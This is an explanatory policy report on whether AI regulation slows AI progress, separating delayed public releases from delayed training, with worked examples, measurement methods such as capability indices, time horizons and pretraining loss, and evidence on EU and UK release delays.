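# Does AI regulation slow AI progress? Telling delayed releases from delayed training

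## From training run to public release: where a rule can cause delay

AI regulation consists of the laws, licences, reporting duties and trade controls that governments apply to companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Politicians, companies and researchers disagree about whether it slows AI progress, partly because "slows" can mean two things. A rule can delay the release of a finished model while the developer's research continues, or it can delay the research itself, so that the next model is developed later. Both lead to a later release date. The difference matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, because a delay in developing them delays advances in what the most capable AI anywhere can do.

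### The stages of a model's life

A company has to order chips before it can train a frontier model. Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so the company must base its order on a guess at its revenue that far ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that a company that buys computing power to match $1 trillion of revenue and then earns $800 billion goes bankrupt (Fortune, February 2026). Expected sales therefore limit how much computing power a company orders, which limits how much training it can do later.

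Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long tasks and refuse harmful requests. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout both stages and can test or use a checkpoint before training ends.

The developer's own staff usually get the model before anyone else. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". Staff versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and some can read the company's code or launch training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to do AI research, and Amodei has described Claude as active in designing the next Claude. Internal use of a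 model is therefore already an early stage of developing the next one.

Safety testing overlaps with internal use and continues until release. Release also takes a good deal of work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists misuse filters, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal review and extra training for everyday tasks such as slide design. The model then goes on sale in its home market, and may go on sale abroad later or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* links the legal obstacles to European launches mainly to data protection rules, and reports no strong evidence of delays from the EU's AI Act.

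Release lag is the time between a model being ready for use inside the company and its public release. Regional delay is the time between release in one market, usually the United States, and release in another. Development pace is how fast the best models improve, whether or not they are public. Pass-through is how many days later a given capability arrives for each day of delay at one stage.

Patel notes that when development speeds up, the same release lag in months means a larger difference in capability between the models staff use and those the public can use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates that this difference at Anthropic averaged about five points on the company's own capability index between late February and late September 2026.

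### Rules sorted by the stage they act on

Some rules apply to the inputs for training, before any model exists. The main example is export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to slow development in another country. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten these controls so that it keeps its advantage in computing power.

Rules on training itself remain mostly proposals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would promise not to train models below a set perplexity until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other measures, partly because companies could game the number. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via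 Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

Under a waiting period, a developer may not use a new model internally to help build more capable ones for a set time. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests nine months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait between 10 and 90 days before staff may use the checkpoint for anything except safety tests. Training may continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next round of training too, but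 decided against it because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better methods would accumulate during the wait and produce a jump afterwards.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, read both laws as requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such reports cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Writing the reports takes staff time but doesn't require developers to delay a model.

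Release rules are the most familiar kind. Amodei wants testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, with power to block or reverse a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar "release gate" at which a regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or more post-training. More post-training would send the model back a stage, so even a release rule can take up researchers and chips that the next model needs.

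Other rules apply to the customer. An employer has to obey discrimination law when it uses software to sort job applicants. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that systems using identifiable health records face extra privacy duties. Such rules mostly affect the developer of a general model by changing how much customers buy.

A single statute can affect several stages, depending on its wording. Kwon and Casper find that the EU AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, while exempting those built solely for scientific research. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, enforcement would start only at external release, so a developer could train a model and use it internally for years without penalty.

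### Two rules with the same first delay

Suppose a company finishes a model every 6 months and releases each one 2 months later. It finishes a model at month 0 and releases it at month 2. Then one of two rules takes effect. Rule A adds 3 months of testing before each release. Rule B delays the start of each training run by 3 months. The table gives the months in which the company finishes and releases each later model.

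| Model | No rule: finished / released | Rule A: finished / released | Rule B: finished / released |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 / 8 | 6 / 11 | 9 / 11 |
| Second | 12 / 14 | 12 / 17 | 18 / 20 |
| Third | 18 / 20 | 18 / 23 | 27 / 29 |
| Fourth | 24 / 26 | 24 / 29 | 36 / 38 |
| Fifth | 30 / 32 | 30 / 35 | 45 / 47 |
| Sixth | 36 / 38 | 36 / 41 | 54 / 56 |

Under either rule, the public waits 9 months for a new model, from month 2 to month 11, instead of the previous 6. Someone who sees only the release dates can't tell the rules apart until month 17, when rule A's second model appears and rule B's does not. The gaps return to 6 months under rule A but stay at 9 under rule B. By month 36, the company has trained six new models under rule A and four under rule B.

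Release lag doesn't show which rule slows development. It rises from 2 months to 5 under rule A, which leaves development alone, and stays at 2 under rule B, which cuts the number of new models by a third. Pass-through to development correctly identifies rule B as the one that slows it. Under rule A, the fourth model is finished at month 24, as it would have been without the rule, so pass-through is zero. Under rule B, four waits of 3 months delay the fourth model by 12 months, to month 36, so pass-through is one day of delay per day of waiting.

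That figure of one is probably too high for real companies, because the example assumes that researchers learn nothing while a training run waits. In practice they would keep improving their methods, and the run that starts 3 months late would produce a better model than originally planned.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to simulate a wait before each new AI system could be used for internal research. A 60-day wait for each system delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best system already cleared, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates come from one group's simulation of a future in which AI does most AI research, and nobody has yet observed how much such waits delay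 progress in practice.

### How a late release can change later training

Rule A leaves the training calendar alone only if nothing that happens after release matters for training. Several things do.

Delaying a release can cost a developer money. In June 2026 the policy writer Dean W. Ball argued that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred government-approved companies.

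How much a company loses depends on who else has to wait. If all its rivals face the same 3 months of testing, each model is still the newest product for as long as usual, only later. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. If the rule doesn't cover open-weight developers, a closed model released 3 months late would have about one month before a free equivalent appears, unless those developers depend on copying it and are delayed too. The shorter lead would reduce the company's revenue and therefore its chip orders. Chips are used one to two years after they are ordered, so the effect on training would come long after the rule.

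A late release also deprives the developer of data, because customers' conversations and tasks can be used for training. The AI Futures Project considers this important enough to pair its proposed limits on research computing with a ban on training on customer data. The amount of data may be modest. Larsen and Dean wrote a hypothetical disclosure of how a company might use its chips, and in it an illustrative figure of only 2 percent of the computing that serves customers feeds into training.

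The effect of a late release on competition is harder to predict. Rivals can study a public model and train on its answers, a practice called distillation, so a late release slows the followers and takes some pressure off the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that China trails the United States by about 4 to 8 months but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. Brinton argues that hidden models instead intensify the race and put more pressure on the leaders, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

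Delaying a release could speed up training by freeing chips. An Anthropic executive explains in an interview transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that the company uses its chips interchangeably for developing models, for its own staff and for customers. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 19 percent of its computing for customers and 64 percent for making models more capable. Moving the whole customer share to that work would increase the computing available for it by about 30 percent. A release delay would free far less, since customers would keep using the older models. A delay could also free staff time. Patel argues that preparing a public release slows research inside the company, so a developer that stops releasing its best models may advance faster.

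Developers can reassign chips and staff within weeks, but lost revenue takes a year or more to reduce spending on data centres. A release rule could therefore speed development up a little at first and slow it down later, and a study that covered only the first year would miss the slowdown.

A legislator could also deliberately make development depend on release. Patel proposes that no developer may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Rule A would then delay development as well as release. A model finished in month 6 would reach the public in month 11 and the company's own researchers in month 14, three months later than without the extra testing.

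### Systems that nobody builds

Under rule B, two models are missing from the first 36 months. They have no release date, test scores or lag, so an analyst who averages over released models leaves them out. The same happens when a company cancels a project, or never proposes it, because it expects a law.

Chappidi and Singh looked for such cases across AI generally. They distinguish non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. They searched a public AI incident database with 2,109 entries for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", removed cases in which the system had only changed or had come back, and kept 91. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in 38 of these according to their text, and 37 according to their table. They also surveyed practitioners, who reported 12 abandoned systems and 5 more that they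 thought their organisations should have abandoned. Law played a part in one of those 17, an internal tool for software engineers that its owners abandoned while still defining the problem. Trouble with data, methods and performance came up in 14.

Much of the large difference between two-fifths in one source and one case in 17 in the other comes from how the cases were collected. Incidents enter the database because someone complained in public, and 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners withdrew them. The survey reached projects that were abandoned early, but 17 cases from volunteers cannot be used to estimate a rate. Neither source was designed to count frontier models that a rule prevented. Chappidi and Singh explain that better data are scarce because abandoned projects get fewer resources and less documentation, and because practitioners were more willing to report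 systems they had continued.

Some projects that seem abandoned have moved elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Counting cancelled projects in one place can therefore overstate the loss to the field, while counting releases can understate it.

### The dispute over speed and national advantage

The case against oversight starts from rivalry with China. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google complained that policymakers had often ignored the harm misguided rules do to innovation and competitiveness. The argument is that compliance takes money and staff away from research, that a review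 lasting months is slow for a field that changes within months, and that researchers and investors can move to countries with fewer rules. If the first country to reach a capability gains a lasting military or economic advantage, even a short delay does serious harm.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects these statements to refute them. Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, calls the position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of unregulated speed brings a lasting lead, that oversight delays development enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer on balance.

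On oversight, Abiri's evidence comes mostly from other industries. Firms in the UK financial regulator's sandbox, a testing programme, got market authorisation 40 percent faster than through the normal procedure. IBM took about 60 percent less time to clear data for use after adopting common standards on where data come from. Abiri also credits environmental standards with pushing carmakers towards electric vehicles. But Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do cause harmful drag, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, which by one estimate raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

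This evidence weakens the claim that all oversight reduces speed, but it does not show that oversight of frontier AI causes no delay. The sandbox figure measures time to market under one regulatory procedure compared with another, not compared with no regulation. The IBM figure covers one step in handling data. None of these examples measures how soon a developer can train its next model. The companies claim a loss of speed but do not say at which stage it occurs, so their statements do not show this either.

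Abiri's argument about short leads has held up better. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Estimates from 2026 still put the American lead at 4 to 8 months, according to the AI Futures Project, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Amodei, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Abiri concludes that such a lead is not worth sacrificing safety rules for. An opponent can argue the reverse from the same figures, because a small lead is easy to lose. By the fourth model, Rule B in the example above would set American developers back 12 months relative to Chinese developers if the latter did not slow down as well, which is more than most of these estimates of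 the lead. Rule A would not directly delay development, but it would give foreign products 3 more months to catch up with American ones on the market.

Some people who expect rules to slow AI still support them. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied, Fortune (2026) reported, that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a revenue threshold. The AI Futures Project goes further and treats slower development as the purpose of regulation. It would give up some of the American lead to gain time to make the technology safe, but would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them.

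## How to tell a late release from slower development

A training delay can produce the same release dates as a longer testing period. The company in the earlier example finishes a model every 6 months and releases it 2 months later. If it postpones one training run by 3 months and then returns to its usual pace, it finishes its next models in months 9, 15, 21 and 27 and releases them in months 11, 17, 23 and 29. The release dates are the same under rule A, which adds 3 months of testing and doesn't change training. The two cases differ only in when the company's own staff got each model, so release dates can't distinguish them, however many models the company releases.

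To tell a late release from slower development, an analyst needs a measure of how good each model is and a date for it that doesn't depend on its launch. Few common measures of AI progress provide both.

### Counting launches

The number of models that a company releases in a year is hard to interpret because the company can split one advance into several small updates or save several advances for one launch. Analysts therefore have to decide which launches count. For one of its data sets, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) kept only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and dropped minor variants. Any such count leaves out models that a company uses internally and never sells.

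If a rule requires 3 months of testing before every launch, a developer also has reason to launch less often and put more into each product. The number of launches then falls even though every training run starts on time. If training is delayed instead, the number may hold steady, because the company can release small updates to its existing model during the longer wait.

### Capability scores by release date

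The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score for general capability. Epoch AI builds it from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, because no single benchmark suits both weak and strong models. Its report sets out the method for a related index of mathematics questions. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is assumed to follow a simple curve:

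σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. A one-unit advantage in ability raises that to 73 percent, and a five-unit advantage raises it to over 99 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded results. A final rescaling puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

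The curve also explains why old benchmarks stop being useful. A model that already answers 99 percent of the questions correctly can become much more capable while its score rises by less than one percentage point. The index therefore depends on a supply of harder tests.

Epoch AI normally plots each model at its release date and keeps only those that beat every earlier one. A model in internal use is missing from the plot until its launch, and its plotted date is then later than when it was developed. If scores rise by 15 points a year and a rule adds 3 months of testing before release, the best public score will be 3.75 points lower than it would have been without the rule. The public trend flattens when the rule begins, then rises at its old rate. Someone who fits a line mainly to the flat part will wrongly conclude that development slowed.

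More frequent launches can make development appear to speed up when it hasn't, because the best public score then stays closer to the best internal one. Epoch AI checked for this by interpolating linearly between successive record models to get a value for each day. Its broad conclusions held, but the check still relied on release dates, so it can't correct for models that companies held back.

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including ECI. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved 2 to 3 times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that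 kind of task, and notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. An analyst studying a rule from 2024 could therefore get different answers from different tests.

### The length of tasks

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures capability in human working time. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

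Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months. At that rate, three months of extra testing would leave the best public time horizon about 40 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only public models. METR can't measure all of them promptly and skips some, so a missing result may be due more to METR's workload than to any rule.

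The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Comparing doubling times before and after a rule would be misleading if models passed through the easier range in only one of the two periods.

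Long tasks are now the main difficulty in measuring time horizons. The fit places the 50 percent point accurately only if the tests include plenty of tasks that the model fails, and timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers can keep rising while research judgement improves slowly. It can also level off just because the test has no harder tasks left.

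### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An analyst who knows the hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved and the length of the run.

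Delaying a model's release doesn't change when its training run used the chips, so data on training compute is useful for studying rules on training and chip supplies. However, outsiders usually estimate compute from models that companies have released or described, so their figures also leave out the training of hidden models.

Compute is also only an input to AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Someone who tracked only compute would have missed that acceleration, and would also miss the effect of a rule that kept researchers from trying new methods while the chips stayed in use.

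### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure behind OpenAI's proposed limits on training. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. It does the same for every token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction.

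OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare their models, and accepted that competitors would learn where OpenAI stood. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

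The record gives the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's reading of the data, describes a trend that breaks in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, compared with about one year at the later rate.

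A training delay is much easier to detect when loss is falling quickly. At the recent, faster rate, a 3-month delay leaves the loss 0.039 higher than it would have been, which is about half the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the earlier, slower rate, the same delay leaves the loss only 0.0055 higher, which would be very hard to detect with 13 models.

A model's loss doesn't depend on when it is released, but METR's fit does, because Cotra and Denain plot the models by release date. They leave OpenAI's one internal model out of the fit. If OpenAI had held every model back for an extra 3 months, the whole curve would have moved 3 months later and looked like a delay in pretraining. OpenAI could solve this by publishing the date each pretraining run ended.

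Loss also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, so a rule that slowed only that work would not have shown up in the loss record.

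Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Models split text into tokens differently, which changes the average per token, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but doubtful.

### Dating models by staff access

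METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, provides a record of Anthropic's models that doesn't rely on launch dates. METR had access to benchmark scores for models the company had not released, and dated those models by the day most employees could first use them.

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on records and interviews.

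The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

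When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also weighed evidence it could not publish. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

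Adding internal models to the data changed the shape of the trend more than its size. The data on public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule this out, and recent internal additions raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) writes in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. Jumps in public data need particular care because a company creates one when it releases a model it has held back for months, even if development has been steady.

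Outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

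Anthropic's public statements are an uncertain substitute. In the public version of its August report, the company said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

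A rule on internal use can also delay the staff-access date. Under a 60-day waiting period, most employees would get a model 60 days later even if its training had finished on time. An analyst studying such a rule should instead use the date when training ended or when the company saved the checkpoint.

### Converting the internal lead into months

Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day in METR's chart and found an average gap of about 5 AECI points. How much time that gap represents depends on how fast scores were rising. dprkay uses 29 points a year for the recent trend in the same chart, and dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period. Five points are therefore about 2 months of progress at the recent rate and about 4 months at the earlier one. The 2-month figure is the better estimate of how far the public was behind Anthropic's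 staff, because Brinton's comparison covers only months in 2026, after the acceleration began.

The average rises to 5.4 points when Brinton counts the time Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export control directive forced the model offline three days after its launch. The best public model was then an older one, while the internal scores in the comparison stayed the same. The extra 0.4 points equal about 5 days of progress at the recent rate. The increase looks small partly because the average covers seven months, and it doesn't measure whether the withdrawal slowed training.

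Some of the gap may come from differences between versions of the same model rather than from delayed release. Two of the internal models in METR's chart share dates with public ones, and dprkay believes each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about 3 weeks of progress.

A constant lag of 2 months produces a gap of 2.5 points when scores rise by 15 points a year and almost 5 points when they rise by 29. Anthropic's gap could therefore have nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026 without any change in its release schedule.

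### Estimating progress without the rule

Even with the right dates, an analyst has to estimate how much progress would have happened without the rule. From METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A rule that cut that speed by a fifth would still leave progress at 1.36 times the historical rate. Comparing the years before and after the rule would then show an acceleration, even though the rule had slowed development.

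Difference-in-differences uses developers outside the rule as a guide to the counterfactual. The estimated effect is:

(regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

Suppose regulated developers gained 15 ECI points a year before a rule and 20 after it, while unregulated developers went from 15 to 28. The regulated group sped up by 5 points a year and the other group by 13. The estimate is that the rule slowed regulated developers by 8 points a year, even though they improved faster after it than before.

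That conclusion requires parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups' trends matched before the rule. Frontier developers' trends have differed. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that began that year, breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If a rule had covered only OpenAI from autumn 2025, an analyst comparing OpenAI's steady rate with Anthropic's doubled one would have found a large slowdown that the rule had not caused. With so few frontier developers, one company's new training method can easily have a larger effect than a rule.

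The choice of unit also affects the result. If one group's time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2 and another's from 4 hours to 8, both have doubled, so the trends are parallel on a log scale. Measured in hours, the increases are 1 and 4, so the trends are not parallel.

The comparison also requires that the rule not affect the comparison group. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too if American companies did, and the estimate of the rule's effect would be too small. Unregulated rivals might instead win customers from the regulated companies and buy more chips, which would make the estimate too large. Companies can also distort the comparison by acting early. For example, if they rush out a model before a rule takes effect, progress looks unusually fast before the rule and unusually slow after it.

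An analyst without a suitable comparison group can project the regulated developers' own past trend, but such projections have recently failed badly. In August 2026, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI progress would be sped up by 1.7 times or more in November below 4 percent. An analyst using that forecast to judge a rule that began in August would probably have concluded that the rule sped up AI development.

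The causes behind a trend also change. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. If a company hired many researchers just as a rule took effect, the faster progress from hiring could hide a slowdown caused by the rule.

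### The pattern each measure should show

The table applies the measures to the same example company. Without a rule, each model adds 7.5 ECI points (15 a year), the time horizon doubles every 4 months, and pretraining loss falls by 0.156 a year. The last column again leaves out what researchers would learn during each wait, so it overstates the slowdown.

| Measure | 3 more months of testing before every release | One training run starts 3 months late | Every training run waits 3 months |
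|---|---|---|---|
| Public releases | One gap of 9 months, then one every 6 months | Same as with more testing | One every 9 months |
| ECI by release date | Settles 3.75 points below the old trend, then rises at the old rate | Same as with more testing | Rises by 10 points a year instead of 15 |
| Time horizon of public models | Reaches each length 3 months late | Same as with more testing | Doubles every 6 months instead of every 4 |
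| Training runs | No change | All later runs finish 3 months late | Four in three years instead of six |
| Pretraining loss, dated by the end of pretraining | No change | Reaches each level 3 months late | Falls by 0.104 a year instead of 0.156 |
| Capability, dated by staff access | No change | Reaches each level 3 months late | Rises by 10 points a year instead of 15 |
| Average gap between internal and public models | Grows from 2.5 to 6.25 points | Returns to 2.5 points after a brief dip | Shrinks to about 1.7 points |

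The internal–public gap is useful when the record is short, because extra testing widens it while repeated training delays narrow it. A rule's effects can also change over time. If lost sales later reduce the company's chip orders, its results will initially match the first column, then move towards the last.

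## Model releases in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Regional delay is easier to measure than slower development. If a model is released in the United States in March and in Europe in May, it was ready by March, and both dates are public. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) collected such dates for 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026.

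GovAI looked for models that companies released later in the EU or the UK than in the US, or never released there. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. A delay of a few weeks counts the same as a permanent absence, so these figures don't measure how long Europeans waited. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

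GovAI then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of 68 cases. It tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56, though not necessarily the only one. In nine others, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three cases in neither group. The 68 cases probably include some models twice, once for each market, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. If so, regulation was the main obstacle in 56 of 750 combinations of model and market, or about 7.5 percent.

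Most of the 375 models were not the best available when they came out, so GovAI also checked when Europeans got whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK never had to wait for it. The EU waited once, for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released on March 4, 2024. Anthropic did not open its web app to EU users until May 14, 71 days later. But it opened the programming interface, which developers use to build a model into their own software, in the EU and the US at the same time, so European companies could use the model from its first day. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five weeks after the web app reached the EU.

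Delays have become rarer. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, GovAI found none that came late to the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies have become more commercial, with experienced compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how the law applies. It now thinks US national security policy, which led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable, may be a greater obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

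### Why data protection law mattered most

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. A company needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people. It must tell them how it uses that information, and they can object. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The UK kept almost the same law when it left the EU. Economists have linked the GDPR to fewer new apps and less venture investment.

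Training a language model on web pages is hard to reconcile with these rules. The pages contain names, opinions and medical details of millions of people whom the developer can't contact to ask for consent. Developers rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this basis could in principle cover AI training. Until then, a developer launching in Europe risked a regulator deciding that its model was unlawful.

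The AI Act could hardly have caused most of the delays. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began on August 2, 2025, so they applied in only the last ten of the 96 months GovAI's data cover. The European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

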